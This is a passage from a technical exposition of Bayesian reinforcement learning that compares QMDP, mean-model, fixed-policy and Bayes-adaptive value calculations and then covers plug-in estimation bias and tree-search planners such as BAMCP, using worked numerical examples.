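Methods for partially observable problems have the same weakness. Littman and colleagues introduced the equivalent calculation for POMDPs in 1995 and called it QMDP. As *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains, QMDP assumes that the state becomes fully observable after one step. Its value for a belief is the highest averaged action value, which is a tighter upper bound than the average of the optimal state values. In the two-option problem, the two bounds are 7.8 and 8, and the true value is 7.7. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable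 Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves the same ordering for each round of value iteration over beliefs.

QMDP does worse in an example from *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025). An agent can guess which of two equally likely hidden states it is in, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can also wait, which earns nothing and gives no information, though the hidden state may switch. The best policy is to guess immediately, for an expected reward of 0.5. QMDP values waiting at γ, which is at least 0.9 in this example, because it assumes the agent will know the state one step later and guess correctly. An agent that acts greedily on QMDP's values would therefore wait forever and earn nothing.

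Looking further ahead reduces the error. In the two-option problem, one more step of exact belief updating lowers the bound on the value after the sure option from 8 to 7.8, the highest averaged action value at that belief. The upper bound for the sure option then falls to 0.6 + 0.9 × 7.8 = 7.62. This is below the unknown option's exact value of 7.7, so the agent can choose the unknown option without solving the whole problem.

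Despite these failures, acting greedily on the averaged value can work well. Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Monte-Carlo utility estimates for Bayesian reinforcement learning*, tested an algorithm that samples N MDPs from the belief, averages their optimal action values and follows the highest average until the next resampling. It collected more reward than the alternatives in experiments on standard exploration problems. One possible reason is sampling error. In the two-option problem, the algorithm tries the unknown option whenever more than 60% of its samples have θ = 1. This happens half the time with N = 1 or N = 3 and about 2% of the time with N = 100, but it never happens with an exact average. Dimitrakakis tuned N separately for each problem, so N may have controlled how much the algorithm explored as well as the accuracy of the estimate.

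### Planning with a policy that never changes

The mean model and the best fixed policy give the same values in the two-option problem because only the rewards are unknown. For a fixed policy and known transitions, expected return is linear in the rewards, so averaging the rewards gives the same result as averaging the returns. This no longer holds when the transitions are unknown, because expected return then depends on products of unknown probabilities over successive steps.

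A machine pays 1 each time its owner runs it. It either survives every run or breaks after the first, with probability one half each, and the owner does not know which. A working machine can be sold for 3. With γ = 0.9, running it forever is worth 10 if it always survives and 1 if it breaks, for an average of 5.5. In the mean model, the machine survives each run with probability one half, independently of earlier runs. Running it forever is then worth only 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82, which is too low because a machine that survives one run will survive every run. Selling for 3 is therefore optimal in the mean model, even though keeping the machine is worth 5.5 on average.

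In *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds*, Dimitrakakis (2011) looks for a good fixed policy by working backwards from the last step. For each state, the algorithm chooses the action with the highest average value across a set of possible MDPs, then records that action's value in each MDP. Computation time grows only linearly with the number of MDPs. In a comparison over eight MDPs, the resulting policy gave a much tighter lower bound than the mean model's policy when the belief was spread out, but the two bounds coincided once most of the probability was on one MDP.

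The method is approximate because it uses the current belief at every later step, even though reaching a particular state can be evidence about θ. Dimitrakakis reports that the approximation is usually good, but it fails in the machine example. On the last step, selling for 3 is better than running for 1. One step earlier, running the machine and then selling it if it survives is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 3 = 2.35, so selling is better again, and the same holds at every earlier step. The calculation leaves out the fact that a machine still working at a later step must be one that always survives.

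A theorem in the same paper shows that if the belief's total change never exceeds ε and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss relative to the Bayes-optimal policy is at most ε/(1 − γ)², or 100ε when γ = 0.9. Trying the unknown option once changes the belief by 1 on this measure, so the bound is 100, even though no policy can earn more than 10. The bound is therefore useful only when the decision maker has little left to learn.

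An agent can recompute its policy as data arrive. Dimitrakakis compared replanning with sampled MDPs to replanning with the mean model on the Chain task, a common test of exploration, over 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps. The mean-model agent often got stuck with a poor policy. An agent that planned with a single sampled MDP explored too much and earned less on average than the mean-model agent, but performance improved steadily as the number of samples grew.

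Replanning helps only if the agent's actions produce informative data. Lidayan and colleagues call an agent "certainty-equivalent" if it follows the best fixed policy under its current belief and recomputes that policy at each step. In their example, a caterpillar is on a weed and γ = 0.95. Eating the weed gives 21 per step, moving between plants gives −5, and the neighbouring bush gives 150 per step with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Among the fixed plans the certainty-equivalent caterpillar compares, staying on the weed is worth 420, moving to the bush and staying there 280, and going back and forth −100. It therefore stays on the weed, learns nothing about the bush, and makes the same choice at every step.

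The missing plan, worth 600, is to visit the bush, eat there once, and return to the weed if there is no food. No fixed policy can express it, because the caterpillar must act differently at the bush depending on what it finds. Even a caterpillar already at the bush would undervalue a first bite. If it plans to return to the weed whatever happens, it values the bite at 15 + 0.95 × 394, or about 389, although the paper prints 369. The true value is 637, because a caterpillar that found food would change its plan and stay.

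Values that assume no learning keep the caterpillar on the weed, and so does the posterior mean of optimal values. The posterior mean is about 650 for eating the weed and 617 for moving, because it assumes that the caterpillar will know what the bush holds after one more step on the weed. The Bayes-adaptive values are about 591 and 600, so moving is better.

### Myopic and QBRL methods

Fellows and colleagues use this distinction to criticise existing model-free Bayesian methods, which learn action values without first learning a model of the transitions. They sort these methods into two families. "Myopic" methods use the current posterior at every future step, as in the mean model. They may plan over a long horizon, and are myopic only in leaving out future updates to the posterior. "QBRL" methods, named by analogy with QMDP, average the optimal action values over the posterior. Fellows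 and colleagues conclude that both can be arbitrarily far from Bayes-optimal, and therefore propose an alternative, the Bayesian Exploration Network.

The two-option problem is a counterexample for the myopic family, since acting on the mean model yields 6 when 7.7 is available. The argument about QBRL needs more care, because the paper describes QBRL policies in two ways that are not equivalent. It first defines a QBRL policy as one that takes the action with the highest averaged value. A theorem then describes the policy as a posterior mixture of optimal policies, meaning that the agent chooses each action with the probability that the action is optimal under the current belief.

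In the two-option problem, the greedy policy always takes the sure option and earns 6, while the Bayes-optimal policy earns 7.7. The mixture chooses each option with probability one half, because that is each option's probability of being optimal, and chooses again at each step until it has tried the unknown option. Its value V satisfies V = 0.5 × 7.7 + 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.9V), which gives about 7.55, close to the Bayes-optimal value.

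The paper's counterexample is a version of the tiger problem, a standard test for planning under partial observability. One of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold, and the tiger stays behind the same door throughout. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −500, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can instead listen, which gives a reward of −1 and points to the correct door with probability 0.85 and to the wrong one with probability 0.1. The prior assigns equal probability to the tiger being behind each door, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An agent that knew where the tiger was would open the other door at every step, for a value of 100.

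The mixture opens a door at random on the first step. If it finds gold, its total reward is 100. If it finds the tiger, it loses 500 and then collects gold from the next step on, for a total of −500 + 90 = −410. The average is −155. Listening forever gives a total of −10, so the mixture cannot be Bayes-optimal. The paper gives −155 for the wrong door and −27.5 for the average, but this arithmetic error does not change the conclusion.

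This result does not apply to the greedy policy. The averaged value is −155 for opening either door and −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89 for listening, so a greedy agent listens. It keeps listening until it has two more hints for one door than for the other, at which point opening the favoured door has an averaged value of about 93. If the remaining 5% of listens reveal nothing, the Bayes-optimal policy follows the same rule and is worth about 69. The greedy policy is therefore optimal in the tiger problem and the mixture is disastrous, although the mixture was the better of the two in the two-option problem.

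However, the greedy agent listens for a poor reason. The averaged value of listening is calculated as if the agent will know the tiger's position at the next step, and the same would be true of any other harmless action. If the agent could also wait, with no penalty and no hint, waiting would have an averaged value of 90 against 89 for listening, and the agent would wait forever. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes the general point that under QMDP any reduction in uncertainty is "merely incidental".

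The theorem that connects the two descriptions also appears to be wrong as stated. According to the theorem, the mixture of optimal policies has the highest expected return among all posterior mixtures of policies that may depend on θ. That class includes always listening, which is the same policy for every θ and returns −10, while the mixture returns −155. The proof equates an agent that acts on the true θ, which would earn 100 in the tiger problem, with one that draws its action without knowing the true θ, which earns −155. The broader conclusion that QBRL methods can miss the Bayes-optimal policy still holds, but it needs a separate example for each definition: the tiger problem for the mixture and the two-option problem for the greedy policy. The paper's tiger experiments use the mixture as the "contextual" comparison policy, so they do not measure the performance of greedy averaging.

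### When the values agree

All five values are equal when the belief is certain, because there is only one θ to average over or plug in. They also converge as data narrow the belief, provided the agent keeps taking actions that produce such data. The greedy decision maker in the two-option problem never takes such actions, so its averaged and Bayes-adaptive values never converge.

Even under uncertainty, all methods that average over the belief give the same value on the last step or when γ = 0, namely the expected immediate reward. The plug-in value can still differ, because the most probable reward may not equal the mean.

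The posterior mean of optimal values, the best fixed policy and the Bayes-adaptive calculation also agree when one policy is optimal for every θ that the belief allows, because knowing θ would not change the decision maker's behaviour. If only the rewards are unknown, the mean model agrees with them too. Suppose that the sure option paid 1.2, more than the unknown option could pay. All four methods would value the sure option at 12 and the unknown option at 0.5 + 0.9 × 12 = 11.3. The plug-in value of the unknown option would be 11.8 or 10.8, depending on the estimate, but the recommended action would be the same. If the transitions are unknown, the mean model can give a different value, because multiplying average probabilities over several steps distorts the return even of a fixed policy.

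## Bias and variance in values computed from an estimated model

The distortion from averaging transition probabilities is easiest to study with the policy held fixed, so that there is nothing to maximise. For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, R the vector of expected rewards and V the vector of values. Then V = R + γPV, and solving for V gives

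V = (I − γP)^-1 R = R + γPR + γ²P²R + …

where I is the identity matrix. V is linear in R but not in P, whose higher powers multiply transition probabilities together. The mean model can therefore misvalue even a fixed policy, as it did with the machine that either always survives or breaks after one run. The figure to compare it with is the posterior mean value, the average of V over the possible matrices P. Action values have the same problem, since each is an immediate reward plus a discounted average of these state values.

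### Using one unknown probability twice

Suppose a process gives a reward of 1 at each step until it ends, and it continues after each step with probability p. The posterior puts equal probability on p = 0.8 and p = 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. For a known p, the value is 1/(1 − 0.95p), which is 4.17 for p = 0.8 and 20 for p = 1. The posterior mean value is 12.08, but the value under the mean model, which has p = 0.9, is only 6.90.

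The gap grows with the number of steps. The probability of surviving two steps is 0.82 when averaged over the possible values of p and 0.81 in the mean model. For twenty steps, the two figures are 0.51 and 0.12. A process that has lasted twenty steps almost certainly has p = 1 and will keep going, but the mean model gives it a 10% chance of failing at the next step.

The mean model can also overestimate the value. Suppose a prize of 100 requires one success followed by one failure, both governed by the same p. The probability of winning is 0.16 if p = 0.8 and zero if p = 1, so the prize is worth 8 on average, ignoring discounting. The mean model gives 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 9. Both errors come from the variance of p, which is 0.01. The average of p² is the square of the mean plus the variance, and the average of p(1−p) is the product of the means of p and 1−p minus the variance.

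If the two steps depended on different, independent probabilities, the average of the product would equal the product of the averages and the error would disappear. The mean model is therefore exact for a fixed policy when the unknown parameters are independent and no path uses the same one twice. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to derive a Bellman equation for the posterior variance of a value. The paper assumes that the transition probabilities of different states are independent and that no state recurs within an episode. It calls the second assumption "non-restrictive" because adding the time step to the state turns any loop into a chain of distinct states. But in the survival example every state in that chain would share the same p, so the independence assumption would fail. The mean model's 6.90 would be correct only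 if a new p were drawn at every step.

### A second-order correction

When the belief is narrow, a short formula recovers most of the gap. Write P = P̄ + Δ, where P̄ is the posterior mean and the error Δ averages to zero, and let X = (I − γP̄)^-1. Expanding the inverse in powers of Δ gives

(I − γP)^-1 = X + γXΔX + γ²XΔXΔX + …

The term with a single Δ averages to zero. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2004), in *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation*, drop everything beyond the quadratic term. With known rewards that depend only on the state, this leaves

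E[V] ≈ V̄ + γ² X E[ΔXΔ] V̄

where V̄ = XR is the mean model's value. The correction needs only the variances and covariances of the transition probabilities, which have simple formulas for Dirichlet beliefs. If rewards depend on the transition taken, errors in P also produce errors in R, and the formula gains another term.

In the survival example, the correction is 0.95² × 6.90³ × 0.01, or about 2.96. It raises the estimate from 6.90 to 9.86, well short of the posterior mean value of 12.08, because the belief about p is too wide for a quadratic approximation. If the two possible values of p were 0.89 and 0.91 instead, the posterior mean value and the corrected estimate would both be 6.926.

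Mannor and colleagues also derive a classical, non-Bayesian version, in which the true P is fixed and the estimate varies between datasets. The bias has the opposite sign. Suppose the true survival probability is 0.9 and the data yield an estimate of 0.8 or 1.0, equally often. The estimated values average 12.08 but the true value is 6.90, so the plug-in value is too high on average. In the Bayesian calculation the estimate is fixed at 0.9 and the truth varies, so the plug-in value is too low, and a correction designed for one setting would increase the error in the other.

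The classical result assumes that the number of observations from each state is fixed in advance. Grünewälder and Obermayer (2009), in *The Optimal Unbiased Value Estimator*, show that dropping this assumption can change the bias. Suppose an observer watches one process with p = 0.9 until it fails, and estimates p by the fraction of steps it survived. This estimate averages about 0.74, because every record ends in a failure. Without discounting, the plug-in value equals the observed lifetime, which averages 10, the true value. With γ = 0.95, the plug-in value averages about 5.8, below the true 6.90. Grünewälder and Obermayer also prove that plug-in values based on observed frequencies are unbiased whenever no state can recur, which is the classical counterpart of the condition in Luis and colleagues.

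### The mail-order study

Mannor and colleagues measured the size of these errors with data from a mail-order catalogue firm, covering 1.72 million customers and more than 160 million transactions. At each mailing date, the firm decides whether to send each customer a catalogue. The study sorted customers into 64 states by how recently they had bought, how often they bought and how much they spent, with four levels for each. It then estimated the value of the firm's existing policy separately from different segments of the data.

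The value from the full dataset, averaged over the states, was $5.88 per customer. With 0.66 million transitions per segment, the estimates had a standard deviation of $0.35, which the paper gives as 6.4% of the value. With 16.26 million, it was $0.16, or 2.9%. The standard deviation roughly halved with 25 times as much data, but it would have fallen to a fifth if it were inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The paper's variance formula fits these data less tightly than simulated data, and the paper attributes this to customers not following a true Markov process. That may also explain why the standard deviation fell so slowly.

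The journal version, *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2007), reports bias and standard deviation as percentages of the value for several discount factors. Each estimate uses about 1.6 million observations.

| Discount factor | Average size of bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12% | 3.57% |
| 0.9 | 0.14% | 3.37% |
| 0.98 | 0.42% | 3.33% |
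| 0.996 | 2.38% | 5.26% |

The standard deviation exceeds the bias at every discount factor, though by much less when γ is close to 1, where long products of transition probabilities carry more weight. The 2007 paper proves that the ratio of standard deviation to bias grows at least as fast as the square root of the smallest sample size if all the samples grow together. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the standard deviation only in proportion to 1/√n. The 2004 paper had already concluded that removing the bias is not useful, because the noise is usually larger.

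This advice is reasonable for a firm that wants to forecast its profits from plenty of data, but it is less convincing for choosing between actions. In the survival example, the process has a posterior mean value of 12.08, so someone offered 10 for it should refuse, but a decision maker who used the mean model's value of 6.90 would accept. The standard deviation of the value, about 7.9, is larger than the bias, but it does not affect the choice of anyone who maximises expected reward.

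### Maximising over noisy estimates

Choosing the best policy in an estimated model adds an upward bias, even if the value estimate for each policy is unbiased. The 2007 paper illustrates this with two actions that both have an average reward of zero. If the observed average for each action is normally distributed with variance 1/n, the expected value of the higher one is 1/√(πn). With n = 100 this is about 0.056 per step, so at γ = 0.9 the estimated total is about 0.56, although the true total is zero. When actions are tied like this, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, more slowly than the bias from nonlinearity.

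The policy chosen using 1% of the mail-order observations was overvalued by about 6.3% of the true optimal value of $33.59. Mannor and colleagues recommend choosing the policy on one part of the data and evaluating it on another. This removes the bias from the reported value but does not improve the policy. At a discount factor of 0.98, the policy they chose using 20% of the data was still worth 0.87% less than the optimal one. The firm's existing policy was worth only $28.54 at that discount factor, so the potential gain from optimising was much larger than these errors.

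When rewards are unknown and the prior is correct, comparing posterior means avoids the overestimation that comes from selecting the highest estimate. The posterior mean is already the expected reward given the data, and selecting an option because its posterior mean is high does not change that expectation. Raw averages lack this property because no prior moderates them.

### The case for plug-in planning

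With enough data on every action, plug-in planning is hard to improve on. The standard theoretical setting is a generative model, a simulator that returns an independently sampled next state for any state and action. The planner draws n samples for each state-action pair, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities and solves the resulting MDP. The minimax sample complexity is the smallest number of samples with which some method can guarantee a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the true MDP.

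Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, showed that plug-in planning achieves the optimal rate for discounted problems at every accuracy level, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier proofs had required a small ε or random changes to the rewards. The same two researchers have since removed the extra logarithmic factors. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that for S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, a total number of samples proportional to

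S A log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ ε²)

is sufficient. They also prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor if it fixes the number of samples for each pair in advance. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many samples, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a thousand times as many.

The result concerns growth rates more than practical sample sizes. With 64 states, two actions, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a possible 10, the theorem's explicit constant gives a requirement of about 14.5 million samples of every state-action pair. The guarantee is for the worst MDP, not an average over a prior, so it does not imply that plug-in planning makes the best use of a small dataset. The simulator also supplies data on every action, so the planner never has to decide whether learning about an action is worth the reward lost by trying it.

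Data collected under another policy may cover some actions poorly. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, studies this case for an objective used to fine-tune language models, which subtracts a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Plug-in planning is minimax optimal for this objective with a generative model. When the data come from the reference policy instead, plug-in planning can lose a constant fraction of the highest possible value if the penalty is weak and one state has many rarely tried actions. A likely reason is maximisation bias, since some of those actions will look good by chance. A pessimistic method that lowers the estimates of rarely tried actions avoids the loss.

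### Optimising the average over sampled models

A planner with little data can estimate the posterior mean value directly instead of correcting the value computed from the mean model. *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) draws transition matrices from the posterior, computes the value (I − γP)^-1 R for each, and averages the results. This method does not assume that the errors are small. The same samples can be used to separate epistemic uncertainty (the variance of the value across models) from aleatoric uncertainty (the average variance of the return within a model).

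An algorithm can search for a good fixed policy by letting the policy choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities. The policy's average value across models is a smooth function of these probabilities, so the algorithm can repeatedly adjust them in the direction that increases the average. Drawing new models at each step keeps the policy from overfitting to one finite sample. The search may stop at a local optimum, and solving each model takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states.

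Valdettaro and Faisal tested the method on random MDPs with five states and five actions, with between one and ten observations of each state-action pair. With little data, its policy earned more reward in the true MDP than policies based on observed frequencies, the mean model or a second-order approximation. With more data, the mean model's policy did as well and was sometimes slightly better. They therefore suggest computing both policies and keeping the one with the higher posterior mean value.

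They also applied the algorithm to intensive-care records of sepsis patients, grouped into 752 states and 25 treatments. Compared with planning from observed frequencies, the average estimated probability of survival rose by about 2.1%, and by 17.8% in the state that gained most. These figures come from the posterior that the algorithm used to optimise the policy, not from the outcomes of patients treated under it. The figures also depend on a cautious prior, under which the only possible outcomes of a treatment are death and the states that followed it in the data. An alternative prior added 0.072 imaginary observations for each of the 752 states, about 54 in total. For a treatment with five real observations, over 90% of the predicted probability came from this prior, which made some rarely tried treatments look implausibly good.

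A casino example in the paper shows why the policy may need to choose at random. Each visit costs 1, and the player can leave or play. A win pays 10 at the next step and ends the game, while a loss leaves the player in the casino. The player either always wins or always loses, with equal probability, and γ is 0.99. Under the mean model, each round is an independent even chance, so always playing appears to be worth 7.82. The true average is −45.55, because a player who cannot win keeps paying forever. Never playing is worth −1, although the paper prints 1. The best fixed policy plays with probability 0.69 and is worth 1.34, because a losing player eventually leaves by chance. A player who could react to the result would play once and leave after a loss, which is worth about 3.46.

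## Tree search over future beliefs

The casino player who plays once and leaves after a loss does better than any fixed policy, because the second decision depends on the first result. A planner can find plans like this by starting from the current belief and looking ahead only to beliefs that could follow from it. These possibilities form a tree with the current pair (s,b) at the root. The root has one branch for each action, and each action branches into its possible outcomes, which lead to new states and beliefs. The planner works backwards from the leaves, averaging over outcomes and taking the maximum over actions, until it has a value for each action at the root.

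In the two-option problem, a tree search one step deep values the unknown option at 0.5 and the sure option at 0.6, so it picks the sure option. With two steps, the unknown option is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 1.22 and the sure option 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.14. The two-step search therefore picks the unknown option, which is the right action, although both values are far below the full values of 7.7 and 7.53.

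Most problems need deeper trees, and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with depth, so the methods below avoid building most of the tree.

### Sampling outcomes

Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng developed for ordinary MDPs, draws a fixed number C of outcomes for each action instead of listing every possible outcome. With |A| actions, a tree of depth k has (|A|C)^k leaves, regardless of the number of states. Wang, Lizotte and colleagues (2005) applied the idea to the Bayes-adaptive MDP in *Bayesian Sparse Sampling for On-line Reward Optimization*, where the belief determines the probabilities of the simulated outcomes. With enough samples and depth, the method finds a nearly optimal action at any belief.

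A planner may need many samples to choose reliably. Suppose it samples the unknown option's payment C times and already has the correct value of everything else. Its estimate for the unknown option is 5.4 plus 4.6 times the fraction of payments that were 1, and it chooses correctly if this estimate exceeds 7.53. That happens 62% of the time with ten samples, 76% with a hundred and 99% with a thousand. The planner needs so many samples because the two options differ in value by only 0.17, while a single sample gives either 10 or 5.4. Listing both outcomes would be better here, but that is impossible when an action has thousands of outcomes.

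Wang and colleagues therefore distribute a fixed number of nodes unevenly across the tree. To place each node, their algorithm descends from the root. At each decision it uses posterior sampling, drawing one θ from the belief at that point and taking the action that is optimal for that θ. At each outcome it draws a new result with a fixed probability and otherwise follows one already in the tree. The tree grows deepest below actions that look promising. At a leaf, the algorithm estimates the remaining reward as the highest posterior mean reward times the number of steps left. Posterior sampling only directs the search, and the algorithm chooses its final action using the averages and maxima in the finished tree.

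In tests on five options with success-or-failure payments, lookahead beat simpler rules, but the uneven tree did little better than a balanced one with the same number of nodes. The uneven tree had a clear advantage when the agent could choose any point in a continuous range and nearby points had similar rewards. It used posterior sampling to find good candidate actions, while the balanced tree had to pick them at random. The balanced trees were only one or two steps deep, so the results provide little evidence about long-term planning.

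### Bounds at the leaves

A rough estimate at a leaf can make the search choose the wrong action. Dimitrakakis gives each leaf two values. The upper value is the posterior mean of optimal values, and the lower value is the average return of the mean model's policy. The planner works backwards with both to get a range for every action at the root, and it can discard an action whose upper value is below another's lower value. In the two-option problem, it can discard the sure option after two steps, using the upper value of 7.62 calculated earlier.

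Branch and bound uses the same ranges to choose which leaf to expand next. It picks the leaf with the highest upper value, since the best plan might pass through it. The upper values are estimates, so in each round the algorithm draws and solves one more MDP at every leaf and updates the averages. In the worst case, it must search to a depth of log(Δ(1−γ))/log γ before ruling out an action that is worse by Δ. For Δ = 0.17 and γ = 0.9, this is about 39 steps. The two-option problem is much easier because the bounds meet as soon as θ is known.

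*Learning Is Planning* (Asmuth and Littman, 2011) presents BFS3, an algorithm built on sparse sampling. BFS3 also keeps two bounds at every node. It follows the action with the highest upper bound, then the outcome with the widest gap between its bounds, where more search could reduce the uncertainty most. Asmuth and Littman show that an agent using this kind of search acts nearly Bayes-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps, assuming the search is efficient in every MDP the agent might be facing.

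That assumption can fail in a maze. If the nearest reward is k steps away and k is unknown, the upper bounds stay too high until the tree is complete to depth k. Guez and colleagues point out that even a simulation that happens to reach the reward does not help, because every unexplored path still looks at least as good.

### BAMCP step by step

Guez and colleagues proposed Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning, or BAMCP, in 2012. It drops the bounds and averages the returns of many simulated episodes. The tree stores two numbers for each history h and action a: a count N(h,a) of the simulations that took a after h, and the average return Q(h,a) that followed. N(h) is the total count for h. Each simulation has five steps:

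1. Draw one θ from the current belief.
2. At each history already in the tree, take the action with the highest Q(h,a) + c√(log N(h)/N(h,a)), trying any untried action first.
3. Use θ to generate the outcome, and add the action and outcome to the history.
4. On reaching a history that is not in the tree, add it, then finish the episode with a simple "rollout" policy.
5. For each stored history and action on the path, increase N(h,a) by 1 and add (R − Q(h,a))/N(h,a) to Q(h,a), where R is the discounted return from that point on.

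When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average at the root. It then observes what happens, updates its belief and searches again.

The square root in the second step is large for actions that the search has rarely tried, so the search occasionally returns to them. The constant c sets how often. This exploration bonus applies only to imagined episodes, where it directs computing time. It is not part of the value of any action in the real world.

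An episode ends once every later reward, after discounting, would be below a chosen precision ε. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this happens after 44 steps, the same depth as in the earlier count of 4^44 possible futures. Ten thousand simulations add at most ten thousand histories to the tree, and the rollout policy chooses the actions for the rest of each episode. In the 2012 experiments, this policy acted at random half the time and otherwise took the action with the highest value under ordinary Q-learning, which estimates action values from real experience without a model.

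### Why one draw at the root is enough

BAMCP accounts for learning without updating the belief inside a simulation, because the search tree sorts simulations by their histories. In the two-option problem, half of the simulations draw θ = 1. The unknown option pays 1 in those simulations and 0 in the others. Every simulation that reaches the history "unknown option, 1" therefore has θ = 1, as Bayes' rule requires. After the sure option, both groups reach the same history in equal numbers, so the belief there is still one half.

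The argument is the same for any prior. The probability that a simulation draws θ and then produces a particular history is

b(θ) × Π_i P_θ(s_i+1, r_i | s_i, a_i) × Π_i π(a_i | h_i)

where the products run over the steps of the history and π is the rule for choosing actions. The last product does not contain θ, so it cancels when the probabilities at a node are rescaled to sum to 1. What remains is the prior times the likelihood, which is the posterior. For an option with a Beta(1,1) belief, simulations that drew a high success probability are more likely to reach the history "success", and two thirds of those that get there and try again succeed again. This is the posterior mean under Beta(2,1).

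The cancellation depends on choosing actions from the history alone. If each simulation instead acted optimally for the θ it had drawn, the average returns in the two-option problem would be 7.7 for the unknown option and 7.8 for the sure one, which are the posterior means of the optimal values. BAMCP avoids this error because simulations with different θ share the same counts and averages until they produce different outcomes.

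Sampling at the root greatly reduces computation. For K simulations, it requires K posterior samples and one belief update, while a search that updates the belief at each of T steps requires on the order of KT samples and many belief updates (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014, *Better Optimism By Bayes*).

Lazy sampling reduces computation further. A full draw of θ includes transition probabilities for every state and action, but a simulation visits only some of them. BAMCP draws each set of probabilities only when the simulation first uses it, which made the search 35 times faster in a maze with 264 states. The probabilities must then stay fixed until the simulation ends, because redrawing them from the root belief at every visit would simulate the mean model, without any learning. If the parameters depend on one another, BAMCP draws the shared quantities first and then each new parameter conditional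 on those already drawn.

Guez and colleagues prove that, for a suitable c, the estimated value at the root converges in probability to within ε/(1−γ) of the Bayes-optimal value. With the numbers above, this margin is 0.1. The estimate is biased at first because it averages over early simulations with poor action choices further down the tree. After N simulations, the bias has shrunk in proportion to (log N)/N.

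The theorem gives no error bound for a fixed number of simulations. Any c above the largest reward divided by 1 − γ is suitable. That threshold is 20 when γ = 0.95 and the largest reward is 1, but the experiments used c = 3 at that discount factor. Convergence is slow when two actions are nearly equal in value. Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with the exact Gittins solution on a choice between a sure payment of 0.5 and an option with a Beta(17,19) belief, with γ = 0.95. The two actions have values of 10.084 and 10.088, so the search needs very many simulations to tell them apart, although choosing the wrong one loses only 0.004 in value.

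### The 2012 results

The first tests compared BAMCP with BFS3 and with two methods that do not search over future beliefs, SBOSS and BEB. SBOSS combines several sampled models optimistically, and BEB plans in the mean model with a bonus for rarely tried actions. The table gives the total undiscounted reward for each algorithm's best settings within the time limit.

| Task | Time limit per step | BAMCP | BFS3 | SBOSS | BEB |
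|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double loop, 9 states | 0.25 s | 387.6 | 382.2 | 371.5 | 386 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 1 s | 72.9 | 66 | 59.3 | 67.5 |
| 10 × 10 grid | 1 s | 32.7 | 10.4 | 21.8 | 10 |
| Dearden's maze, 264 states | 1.5 s | 965.2 | 240.9 | 671.3 | 184.6 |

The methods scored similarly on the double loop, but BAMCP was well ahead on the larger grid and the maze, where BFS3 did badly for the reason given above. BEB needed a different bonus for each task, whereas BAMCP used the same c throughout. An older method based on the value of information had scored 817.6 on the maze, closer to BAMCP than any method in the table, but no planning time was reported for that result.

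These scores are now mainly of historical interest because they reflect the computers and competing methods of 2012. But the tasks were large for exact Bayesian planning. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 review, still describes most model-based Bayesian methods as limited to 10 to 20 states.

### Priors with structure

BAMCP can also use priors under which one observation carries information about many states. Guez and colleagues demonstrated this on an infinite grid. Each column has an unknown parameter p and each row an unknown parameter q, and a cell contains a reward with probability pq. Finding a reward makes other rewards in the same row and column more likely. Because θ has infinitely many parameters, the agent could not sample all of it, so lazy sampling was essential. BAMCP collected more reward with the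 correct prior than with one that swapped the distributions for rows and columns.

BAMCP does not require independent Dirichlet beliefs, as the infinite grid shows, but they are a common choice because they require little computation. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning with Incremental Knowledge for Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats independence between state-action pairs as an assumption of BAMCP itself, and criticizes the algorithm for missing structural knowledge as a result.

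Posterior samples are slow to draw under structured priors because the posterior usually has no formula, so the agent has to run a Markov chain that gradually produces samples from it. If one sample took a tenth of a second, a one-second limit would allow only ten simulations. Sampling at the root reduces the number of samples needed, but each one still takes time to draw.

Tree search can still be worth the extra computation. *Better Optimism By Bayes* tests BAMCP on records of 8,124 mushrooms, each with 22 attributes. The agent sees one mushroom at a time and can eat or ignore it. The reward is 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring it. About 52% are edible, so eating at random loses about 4.6 per mushroom. BAMCP used a flexible prior that sorts mushrooms into an unknown number of groups, and it earned a positive return starting with no data.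 Posterior sampling with the same prior did worse. The data did not come from the assumed prior, so the result did not depend on an exactly correct model.

### Sharing values between histories

A tree stores a separate value for each history, even when two histories lead to the same belief. Merging these duplicates helped BAMCP only slightly in the 2012 tests, because the search already concentrates on a few paths. The search wastes more effort by not using simulations that pass through one belief to estimate the values of similar beliefs.

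Guez, Heess and colleagues (2014), in *Bayes-Adaptive Simulation-based Search with Value Function Approximation*, replace the tree with a formula. Their algorithm, BAFA, draws M models at the root and gives each a weight of 1/M. After each simulated outcome, it multiplies each weight by the probability of that outcome under that model. The vector of weights z(h) then summarises the belief, and the action value is

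Q(h,s,a) = z(h)ᵀ W φ(s,a)

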